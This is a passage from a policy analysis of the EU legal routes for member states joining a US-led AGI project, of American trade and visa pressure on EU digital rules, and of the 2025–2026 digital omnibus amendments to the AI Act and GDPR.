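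The F-35 partners had little control over the technology. The United States kept the aircraft's source code, and in 2019 it expelled Turkey, a partner since 2002, for buying a Russian air defence system. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel, partly because of EU rules on arms exports. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court replaced that order with an instruction to reassess the export licence. Human rights organisations had brought the case, so a government could face similar litigation over an AGI project even if the Commission took no action.

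### A defence-only agreement

Germany or the Netherlands could follow the F-35 model and help the US build an AI system solely for military use. The national government would sign the agreement, and the national parliament would normally have to approve it if it were a binding treaty. EU institutions would have no vote. The process could take from a few months to about two years, depending mainly on domestic politics and how much the US government wanted a partner.

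A member state faces little legal risk while the system remains military. The Commission or another member state can go directly to the Court of Justice if it suspects a government of misusing Article 346, and the Court hears such cases in private. In 2008 Italy lost a case over helicopters that it had bought without a tender for its police, firefighters and coastguard. It had argued that the aircraft could also serve military purposes, but only their civilian use was certain. A German government that signed a defence agreement and then gave the system to its tax offices would be in much the same position.

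This route is open to a member state, but the agreement would also have to omit much of MacAskill's plan, which would make the project smaller. It could not restrict civilian training runs, set terms for selling AI products in Europe or cut off trade with other countries, and it could not easily promise a share of the profits from a civilian business. The state would gain a say in a military system, while its companies and hospitals would buy American AI on the ordinary market under the AI Act.

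### An agreement signed with the Union

A mixed agreement is one that the Union and its member states sign together because it involves the powers of both. It could lawfully contain most of MacAskill's plan. The Commission recommends talks, the Council authorises them and later approves the signing, and the European Parliament must consent. Each participating state then ratifies the agreement at home.

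An AGI agreement would need the European Parliament's consent because it would set up joint institutions and cover fields in which Parliament legislates. Parliament has refused consent to an agreement with the US before. In February 2010 it voted 378 to 196 to reject one giving the US access to European bank-transfer data, and it approved a revised version five months later.

Under Article 218(11) TFEU, Parliament, the Council, the Commission or any member state can also ask the Court for an opinion before the Union concludes the agreement. If the Court finds a conflict with the EU treaties, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the treaties. Recent opinions have taken about one and a half to two and a half years. France would have reason to request one if the terms favoured Germany and the Netherlands. A favourable opinion would remove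 most of the legal risk before anyone had spent $1 trillion.

The joint aviation agreement shows how long a mixed agreement can take. The Council authorised talks in 2003, and the parties signed the agreement in 2007 and began to apply it provisionally in 2008. Full ratification took until 2020. Two to four years seems a reasonable guess for how long an agreement on an AGI project would take to reach provisional application, and longer if someone went to the Court.

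A framework agreement might be quicker. The Union would negotiate common conditions with Washington and authorise individual states to sign their own deals within them. The Union is now trying this for border security. Since 2022 the US has required countries in its visa waiver programme to share information that helps it check travellers' identities. According to the Atlantic Council, member states wanted to bargain together this time, and the Commission considered the demand a matter of EU visa policy. The Council of the European Union authorised negotiations in December 2025 (*Council Decision (EU) 2025/2640*).

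Cuomo (2026) reports in *EU–US* that talks began in January 2026 and that the Commission had a text ready for the Council by 10 September. The Council must sign it and Parliament must consent before member states can conclude bilateral agreements. The American deadline is 31 December 2026, and the Council does not appear to have signed yet. eucrim's *EU Council Moves Ahead on Data Sharing for US Border Purposes* adds that Denmark and Ireland are not taking part, so a framework does not need all 27 states. A draft of the Council's mandate would have required states to align any earlier bilateral deals with the framework, reducing the advantage of signing first.

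This model would suit an AGI project with two EU founders better than a treaty that all 27 states had to ratify. Berlin and The Hague would still need support from governments without founders' seats. The Council would probably decide by qualified majority, so France could not block the framework alone, but it could with three other states if the four had more than 35 percent of the EU's population. Those governments would probably ask for something in return, such as a founder's seat for the Union. MacAskill's plan does not offer one, though he does want the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington. The main burdens of this route are the time and the bargaining.

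### A treaty signed alone

Germany could also sign the whole of "Intelsat for AGI" by itself, about as fast as it could sign a defence agreement, and accept the consequences. But the treaty would breach EU law from the start, so this route is barred under the definition used here.

The Commission would send a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion, and then sue under Article 258 TFEU. If the process took as long as it did over Open Skies, the judgment would come in the 2030s. The Court can normally impose fines only in a second case, after a state has ignored the first judgment. A government that expected trillion-dollar training runs before the end of the decade, as MacAskill does, might conclude that enforcement would come too late to matter.

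That would be risky, because the Court can order a state to stop while a case is still running. Another member state can also bring the case. In February 2021 the Czech Republic sued Poland over a coal mine near their border. The Court ordered Poland to stop mining in May and imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day in September for disobeying. If Germany began to embargo French AI companies, France could ask for a similar order within weeks.

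Private companies could go to court without waiting for either government. A developer in Munich, for example, could ask a German court to set aside the ban on its training run, even though the ban implemented a treaty.

If the Court of Justice ruled against Germany, Germany would still be bound by its commitments to the United States. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can escape a treaty by arguing that it lacked the power to sign only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Article 351 TFEU protects treaties from EU law only if they were concluded before 1958 or, for states that joined later, before they joined. Germany's aviation agreement with the US dated from 1955, but the Court refused to extend that protection to the commitments added in 1996.

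Germany could then have paid for its share and built the data centres, only to have to choose between paying fines to the EU and breaking its commitments to the US. The US would also have reason to hesitate, since a German court could suspend parts of the deal at any time. If the US wanted reliable access to German sites and Dutch machines, it would do better to ask for a defence agreement or wait for the Union to join.

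## How Washington and industry press against EU digital rules

The United States could also press the EU to change the rules that would hinder a joint project. The Trump administration has used diplomacy, tariffs and visa bans against European digital law since February 2025, though mostly over measures other than the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest online platforms may favour their own services. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to deal with illegal content. Several member states also tax the revenue of large internet companies through digital services taxes, and France's rate has been 3 percent since 2019.

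### Diplomacy

Vice President JD Vance set out the American position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and criticised the DSA and the GDPR for the costs they impose on American companies. He called for lighter rules but threatened no specific penalty. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised at the summit to cut red tape and defended the AI Act as a single set of rules in place of 27 national ones. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration.

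According to Bloomberg, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several national governments in April 2025 to oppose the draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July, ten weeks late, and kept its chapter on safety and security.

The two sides began more regular talks in 2026. On 1 April the Commission said it was discussing a dialogue with Washington on digital technologies and markets, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*. Crofts and Hirst (2026) report in *EU says US tech talks will ‘clarify’ approach not meddle in enforcement* that EU officials stressed the dialogue would clarify contested policies and would not be a joint committee on enforcement cases. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that month that the Commission was discussing the DMA with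 his government "really for the first time ever". Smaller European technology firms, which benefit when the Commission enforces the DMA against their larger rivals, were uneasy. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *EU-US tech talks* argues that enforcement delays limit these firms' market access.

American resistance to AI safety commitments extends beyond EU law. In autumn 2026, France proposed that the G7 governments coordinate safety evaluations of advanced models and share information about incidents. The Trump administration blocked the agreement, according to *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026). Since the administration rejected sharing this information with its G7 allies, it would probably not welcome the AI Act's reporting duties in a project it led.

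### Tariffs and trade investigations

The administration has relied mainly on three laws for its tariffs. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on national security grounds and is the legal basis for the 50 percent rate on steel and aluminium. Trump used a 1977 emergency-powers law to set tariffs country by country, until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it did not authorise them. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 is best suited to disputes over foreign regulation.

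Under Section 301, the Trade Representative investigates a foreign practice and can respond with tariffs or other restrictions if the practice burdens American commerce and is either discriminatory or "unreasonable". A practice can be unreasonable without breaching any trade agreement, so Washington would not have to prove that the AI Act treats American firms worse than European ones. Before acting, the office would generally publish a notice, take comments and hold hearings. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) points out that the tariffs can also fall on goods unrelated to the dispute.

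Trump ordered officials to study such tariffs in a memorandum of 21 February 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the DMA and the DSA will face scrutiny and attacks digital services taxes at length. EPI's *Presidential Memorandum on Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* interprets the memorandum as also covering consumer privacy laws, which would include the GDPR.

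Trump and von der Leyen reached a trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, and the two sides published a joint statement on 21 August. The EU agreed to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. The United States set a 15 percent tariff on EU goods and kept its 50 percent tariffs on metals, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025). Both sides promised to address "unjustified" digital trade barriers. The EU also confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make large content companies pay telecoms operators for the traffic they generate.

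In the joint statement, the EU said that it intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and plans to align its technology security requirements with those of the United States. An AGI project would need commitments of that kind from its European hosts. But the statement is not legally binding (German Marshall Fund, 2025), and it does not mention the AI Act, the DMA or the DSA. The Commission insisted that it had changed no EU rules and, in a document quoted by ESG Dive, denied that it would give American companies more favourable treatment under any EU regulation.

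Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened to impose more tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes or rules like the DMA and the DSA, and to limit exports of American chips to them. For a government that hoped to host part of an AGI project, losing the chips would be worse than almost any tariff.

In September 2025 the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion under the EU's general competition rules, although its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had argued for a delay. Trump responded by threatening a Section 301 investigation, according to *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (Fortnam, 2025).

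In November the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made an offer instead. He said in Brussels that Washington would deal with the steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU found a "balanced" way to apply its digital rules to American companies. Euronews (2025) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, responded by stressing the importance of the DMA and the DSA. Less than two weeks later the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA.

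The Trade Representative's office then threatened European service companies by name in a post on 16 December, which said that US law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services". Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists DHL, SAP, Amadeus, Capgemini, Publicis and Mistral AI among those named. Mistral is Europe's leading developer of general-purpose models, so the threat extended to the AI industry even though the dispute was about other laws.

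### The trade dispute in 2026

After the Supreme Court's ruling, the administration used Section 301 to rebuild its tariffs. In March it opened two broad inquiries, one into forced labour and the other into excess factory capacity (Jones, 2026, *US proposes Section 301 tariffs on China, EU and dozens of countries*). Neither concerned digital rules. In June Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

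Twenty-five members of Congress asked Trump in July to investigate EU trade practices. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Greer said in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". The next day Trump promised an immediate Section 301 investigation and said the penalties would be reversed. *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026) reports that the Commission welcomed talks but said it would preserve its regulatory "autonomy".

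The promised investigation does not appear to have begun. TrendForce pointed out on 27 July that Trump's post did not formally start one. Four months later, Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, still described an American probe of "digital discrimination" as something to come.

Washington revived its pressure on the EU in August 2026, this time over environmental law. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, demanded changes to two laws on companies' supply chains and sustainability reporting, saying the EU had promised these changes in the trade deal. In an accompanying document, the US threatened "any actions necessary", CTV News reported. The Commission replied that "neither our rules framework nor our regulatory autonomy are up for negotiation", Payne and Abnett reported in *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments*.

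The latest tariff proposal, of 25 November, covers the EU and 13 other economies. *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) reports that the stated reason is excess factory capacity and that the administration hopes to finish the hearings and other steps by January. The EU can retaliate with a package of countermeasures covering €93 billion of American goods, which it has suspended but can reactivate at any time, according to the European Commission (2026). The EU did not use these countermeasures against the forced-labour tariffs in July because those tariffs stayed within the 15 percent limit in the trade deal.

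### Visa bans

On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner from France who had overseen the DSA. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. The department accused them of pushing American platforms to censor Americans and said it could extend the list.

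The legal power comes from immigration law, which lets the secretary of state exclude foreigners whose presence could have serious consequences for US foreign policy. It requires no hearing and no finding that anyone broke a law. Breton had also overseen the AI Act as it went through the EU's institutions, but the State Department objected to his work on the DSA. In August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on X, Breton had publicly warned Musk about his duties under that law.

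The Commission condemned the bans and asked Washington to explain them, and President Macron called them intimidation. Ahmed, who lives in the United States, persuaded a federal judge to temporarily block his arrest and deportation. The bans did not make the EU amend the DSA or withdraw the fine on X, but they could still deter individuals. For example, an AI Office official who might have to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco needs American permission to enter the country.

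### How much of the pressure concerned the AI Act

| American measure | Main target | Legal power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | AI regulation, the DSA and the GDPR | None needed |
| Memorandum, February 2025 | Digital taxes, the DMA and the DSA | Mainly Section 301 |
| Letter on the Code, April 2025 | The AI Act | None needed |
| Joint statement, August 2025 | Network usage fees and "unjustified" digital barriers | Emergency powers and Section 232 |
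| Chip and tariff threat, August 2025 | Digital taxes, the DMA and the DSA | Not specified |
| Threat over Google fine, September 2025 | Competition law | Section 301 |
| Steel offer, November 2025 | The DMA and the DSA | Section 232 |
| Threat to European service firms, December 2025 | Fines, taxes and lawsuits against American firms | Section 301 |
| Visa bans, December 2025 | The DSA | Immigration law |
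| Tariff threat, June 2026 | Digital taxes | Not specified |
| Threat over Google fine, July 2026 | The DMA | Section 301 |
| Demands on sustainability, August 2026 | Supply-chain and reporting laws | Not specified |
| Tariff proposal, November 2026 | Factory capacity | Section 301 |

Only two of these thirteen measures mainly targeted AI regulation, and both were diplomatic and came in the first half of 2025. Nine concerned platform rules, competition law or digital taxes, and two had nothing to do with digital policy. The counts would differ slightly if the events were divided differently, and some American complaints are worded broadly enough to cover any EU law. But no tariff threat or visa ban appears to have named the AI Act.

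One likely reason is that no American company had yet been fined under the AI Act. Trump's threats of September 2025 and July 2026 each came within a day of a fine on Google, and the December threat followed the fine on X. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026 and has not yet done so. If its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic end in a large fine, the AI Act could quickly become as much of a target as the DMA.

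### What the companies did

Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. About two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had signed by the time the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

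The three companies that MacAskill names as possible contractors for an AGI project all signed the Code, even though their government had opposed the draft. But Google warned when it signed that the Act and the Code could slow European AI development.

Some of the demand for weaker rules came from Europe. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the AI Act's main duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesperson said the next day that there would be no pause, and on 10 July Mistral announced that it would sign the Code. In November, however, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems as part of the digital omnibus.

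American trade bodies wanted much the same. In June 2025, CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called for a pause. That October, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, a third more than two years earlier. That sum includes spending by European companies and lobbying on every kind of digital policy, so we cannot tell from it how much was spent on the AI Act.

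The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from several large technology companies, has supported the tougher measures. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) describes how an investigation of the DMA might work if talks fail. In July 2026, ITIF welcomed Trump's announcement of such an investigation.

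### The dispute over costs

In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, ITIF's case against the AI Act itself, Nagrath (2026) argues that the burden falls mostly on American companies because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. Chinese firms have 0.03 percent of the European chatbot market, so Nagrath argues that they have little to comply with and can put the money they save toward catching up.

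These figures show who has to comply, but not what compliance costs, and they are not evidence of unequal treatment. The AI Act's threshold depends on computing power, so Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI once its models pass that threshold. A Chinese company that won a large share of the European market would also have the same duties. American firms pay more in total because they sell more, as with sales taxes or car safety rules.

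A neutral rule can still be unfair if lawmakers choose a threshold that applies mainly to foreign companies. Negotiators set the AI Act's threshold at 10^25 operations in December 2023, when probably only American models exceeded it, but they were trying to identify the most capable models, and those were American. The complaint has more force against the DMA, under which the Commission decides which companies count as "gatekeepers". Six of the seven it had named by the end of 2024 were American, and the other was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

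Nagrath's better argument is about fines, because the AI Act bases the maximum on a company's worldwide revenue from all its businesses. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, and it projected $13 billion a year from AI. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the maximum fine is 3 percent of total revenue, or about $8.5 billion, which is 65 percent of the projected AI revenue. Nagrath uses the 7 percent maximum for banned practices such as social scoring, which would be $19.7 billion, more than the whole AI business brings in. Even at 3 percent, a diversified company risks much more than a start-up with an equally popular model.

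The Commission rarely imposes fines close to the maximum, however. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, which for Google's parent company would be around $40 billion, but the July fine was about $1 billion. The EU calculates fines for European companies the same way, and it also uses worldwide revenue in data protection and competition law.

Estimates of compliance costs are older and concern high-risk systems. A 2021 study for the Commission put them at up to about 17 percent of the cost of developing such a system, or some €29,000 for one that costs €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF, used the study to predict a €31 billion cost to the European economy over five years. Several of the study's researchers objected. They said the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to make up 5 to 15 percent of all AI, and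 only to firms with no relevant safeguards in place. If a tenth of AI spending went on high-risk systems, compliance would cost at most 1.7 percent of all AI spending.

Neither side's figure is much use for an AGI project, because both predate the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Leading laboratories already test their models for dangerous abilities and publish safety frameworks, so the extra paperwork is probably cheap compared with a training run that costs billions. Delay may matter more than paperwork. Meta held back some of its models from Europe in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty, mainly over data protection, and estimates based on paperwork would not include sales lost this way.

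### What the pressure obtained

The EU's clearest digital concession is its promise not to adopt network usage fees. It gave up little, since many member states had already opposed the idea. The EU also cut its tariffs on American industrial goods, though the European Parliament attached conditions. According to the law firm Steptoe, the cuts expire in December 2029 and could be suspended if Washington does not carry out its side of the deal by the end of 2026.

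Washington seems to have influenced digital taxes more easily than EU regulations. Greer claimed in April 2026 that American pressure had helped stop France from doubling its tax to 6 percent, according to The Korea Times (2026). That is plausible, because French ministers had warned of retaliation. Canada abandoned its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. An EU member state can quickly drop its own tax, but it cannot change the AI Act alone. Washington could therefore get faster results from a single member state, but only on matters that the state still controls.

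The EU's largest documented retreats were in environmental law. Payne and Abnett report that the EU softened its rules on deforestation and methane after American criticism. It also limited its supply-chain law to the largest companies and delayed it to mid-2029, though European businesses and Qatar had pressed for changes too. It is similarly hard to isolate the effect of American pressure on the digital omnibus, because both American officials and European companies had reason to want it.

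The pressure did not stop enforcement. The Commission fined X after Lutnick's offer and Google after Trump's repeated threats. Trump's hostility has also brought some European leaders closer together. When he attacked Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in the summer of 2026, other leaders who had been cool towards her defended her, according to AP (2026).

The EU has revived the idea of a digital levy. In July 2025, less than two weeks before the Turnberry deal, the Commission left a levy out of its plans for funding the EU budget. By late November 2026, António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, had included one in a budget proposal. It would apply to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million, including Google, Meta and Amazon. Raw Story reports that many governments had become less wary of a clash with Washington after Trump's party lost the midterm elections.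 "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" one EU diplomat said. However, Ireland and Malta oppose the levy, and a new source of EU revenue needs every government's agreement, so either could block it even without US pressure.

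## What the 2025 and 2026 simplification changed and left in place

While the US government was pressing for weaker rules, the EU was already loosening some of them. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of two bills. One amends the AI Act and became law in July 2026. The other would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies and cyber incident reporting, but the Parliament has not yet agreed its position on it.

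### How the AI bill became law

The AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so a law postponing them had to be in force by then. The Parliament settled its amendments in March, but its talks with the Council broke off at the end of April after twelve hours. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026) claims that the Parliament's largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), stalled the talks on orders from German chancellor Friedrich Merz and von der Leyen. Arba Kokalari, a lead negotiator from the EPP, replied that the Council had to show it was serious about cutting overlapping rules, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

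The two sides reached a deal by mid-May. The Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council gave final approval on 29 June, and the law came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

The vote was less close than the first reactions had suggested. In November 2025 the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left were all planning to reject the Commission's proposals, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. The Parliament and the Council then made the AI bill stricter in several places. The Commission had proposed replacing companies' duty to train their staff in AI with encouragement from governments, but the final law keeps the duty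 in a weaker form. It also adds a ban that was not in the Commission's proposal.

The dates in the adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compare with the original ones as follows:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, exams and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
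| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

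### What the new AI rules would mean for an AGI project

The longest delay, of 16 months, applies to high-risk uses. It would mostly help the project's European customers and companies that build specialised systems on its model. For example, a ministry that used the model to screen job applicants would not have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights until December 2027. Uuk reports that the Commission is still consulting on the template for that assessment.

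If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The later date therefore lets more systems qualify for this exception. But public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case, and a frontier developer changes its products so often that it could rarely rely on the exception.

An AGI project might gain nothing from the delay, because it might have nothing to sell before the new dates. A project that entered the European market in 2029 would face the same high-risk rules as before, apart from some narrower definitions. The definition of "safety components", for example, no longer includes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger people. Another change takes machinery out of the Act's direct scope and leaves the Commission to write equivalent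 requirements into machinery law. Both changes would affect European manufacturers much more than an American laboratory.

The relief for smaller companies would not reach the project either. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited revenue can now use simplified documentation and face lower maximum fines. But the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise generally excludes companies in which public bodies hold 25 percent or more, so a government-owned project would not qualify however few people it employed. The weaker training duty would apply to the project and its customers, which would have to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer ensure that it is sufficient. This would save little money for an organisation that trains frontier models.

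Other changes add to a project's obligations. The ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers general systems as well as apps made for the purpose. If users can readily get a system to produce such material, the provider may sell the system only with reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Most large developers already have such safeguards, but the Act's highest fines, up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, now apply if those safeguards are inadequate.

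A less noticed amendment, to Article 25, could be more awkward for a secret project. When a European company builds someone else's AI into a high-risk system, it must sign an agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The article now expressly covers suppliers of AI models, and a new clause allows fines for breaches. An American project that classified its training methods might have trouble signing such an agreement. It could refuse to supply companies that make high-risk systems, but it would then lose much of the European market in health, education and recruitment.

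The amended Act also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure and the courts. If the project sold its own assistant, it would therefore deal mainly with one regulator instead of up to 27. If OpenAI sold an assistant based on the project's model, national authorities would supervise the assistant, because OpenAI and the project would not belong to the same undertaking.

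When the AI Office inspects these systems, it can enter and seal business premises in the EU and order a company to explain the systems and keep data. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. The maximum would be about $39 million a day for a company with Microsoft's 2025 revenue, but close to zero for a new project without sales. The office could inspect a project site in the Netherlands if the site held material about a system it supervised, but it could not inspect a site in Tennessee.

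The law gives developers a little more freedom to use sensitive data, such as health records or information about ethnicity, to find and correct bias in any AI system or model. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member of the European Parliament, objected that this ended the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, according to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*. But a developer must show that other data would not work, may not share the data with anyone else, and must delete it once the bias is corrected. These conditions would prevent a national health agency from using the provision to send ten million patients' records to the US.

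The amending regulation leaves in place the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to an AGI project. It does not change the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53, the safety duties in Article 55 or the computing threshold for systemic risk. It also does not widen the exemptions for military use, scientific research and pre-release development. The nearest change is that the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the EU through a separate legal act, but providers can still use an approved code to show compliance. A US-led project that sold its model in Europe would therefore have almost exactly the same model-provider duties as before the amendment.

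### The unfinished changes to the GDPR

The other bill could matter more to a project that needs European data. The Commission proposed two main changes relevant to such a project. The first was a narrower definition of personal data, which would exclude information that an organisation could not reasonably link to a person. The Commission said it was taking account of the Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling on coded data, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

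The change would have done little for a government supplying coded health records, because a health agency that kept the key would still have been handling personal data. It would have helped only the American recipient, which could have argued more easily that the GDPR did not cover the records.

The second change, a new Article 88c, would confirm that organisations can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and a right for people to object. The Commission also proposed a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. Private developers that scrape the web would benefit from both. Article 88c would mainly clarify the law, because data protection authorities already accept legitimate interests as a basis in principle. It would not help the health agency, which cannot rely on legitimate interests. The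 proposal would not change the rules on sending data to other countries, so the project would still need a legal route for each transfer.

The governments took almost a year to agree on these points:

- In February 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a draft without the new definition of personal data.
- On 10 June a further draft dropped Article 88c, after ambassadors had failed to agree two days earlier, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*.
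- Later that month Cyprus withdrew the bill from another ambassadors' meeting because too few states supported it, as Tar (2026), in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*, reports.
- Ireland took over in July and revived the plan to make AI training easier. The campaign group noyb called a leaked Irish paper "digital expropriation".
- On 21 October the Council agreed its position, which keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and adds wording on coded data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

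The Council's position also aims to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes it as weakening data protection. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) quotes Ireland's foreign and trade minister, Helen McEntee, as saying that the position would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights".

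The Parliament has no position yet, and final negotiations cannot begin without one. Its talks had paused by early December because of divisions within the EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The EPP had welcomed the package a year earlier and hoped for its rapid adoption. The GDPR therefore remains as it was, and any change is unlikely to take effect until well into 2027.

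The two bills roughly indicate how quickly the EU could amend its laws for an American project. The AI bill took eight months, with a fixed deadline and a large majority in favour. The GDPR bill has already taken more than twelve months. A member state that promised Washington a change in data protection law would be promising what both the governments and the Parliament have found difficult.

### American pressure or European doubts?

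The push to simplify EU rules began before Trump's second term. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that criticised the burden of EU digital rules. A Commission official told the European Parliament's civil liberties committee that the report was a driving force behind the omnibus. The Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates the Commission's general plan for simpler laws to 11 February 2025, the day Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, so the Commission must have drafted the plan before his speech.

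The case for American influence is stronger for the second half of 2025. In early July the Commission refused to pause the AI Act. It then reached the trade deal with Trump, and in November it proposed to delay the high-risk rules. The Financial Times reported that month that Brussels had been discussing changes to the Act with the Trump administration. American wishes very probably played some part in the Commission's thinking.

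Yet the EU also had its own reasons for the change. Technical standards set out how a company can meet a legal requirement, for instance how to test a hiring system for accuracy. The European standards bodies were supposed to deliver the standards for high-risk AI in 2025 but missed the deadline. Many governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. The adopted law cites both delays as the reason for moving the dates. In June 2025, before the trade deal, Virkkunen had said that she might postpone parts of the Act if the standards were not ready.

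European governments and companies also asked for relief. Company heads requested a pause in July 2025, Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules in September, and France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay the day before the Commission published its proposal. On data protection, Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* reports that the Czech Republic, Finland and Poland suggested targeted amendments to the GDPR, while Germany wanted a broader revision.

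European and American demands are sometimes hard to separate. Digital Watch notes that one supporter of reopening the GDPR, the Finnish member of parliament Aura Salla, used to run Meta's lobbying office in Brussels. The trade body CCIA Europe asked for a more ambitious review as soon as the omnibus appeared. American companies that sell hiring software and medical AI in Europe also gain from the delay.

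The content of the AI omnibus is better evidence than its timing, and it suggests that Parliament and the Council were probably not trying mainly to please Washington. Most American threats had concerned platform rules and digital taxes, and the US Mission's letter had opposed the Code of Practice. The omnibus left alone the duties on general-purpose models and the main obligations of the DMA and the DSA. It mostly changed the rules on high-risk systems, which affect European manufacturers, hospitals and employers, and it was especially lenient on machinery, a major German industry. The legislators also added the ban on non-consensual intimate images a few months after a scandal over such images generated by Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI.

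European causes therefore seem sufficient to explain the delay to the AI Act. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to act or led it to make the proposal sooner. Its effect could be larger than the public record suggests, because private talks leave few traces. The role of American pressure in the GDPR bill is harder to judge. American AI developers would benefit greatly from easier training on personal data, but so would European ones, and the governments have already removed the change to the definition of personal data.

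### The charge of retreat

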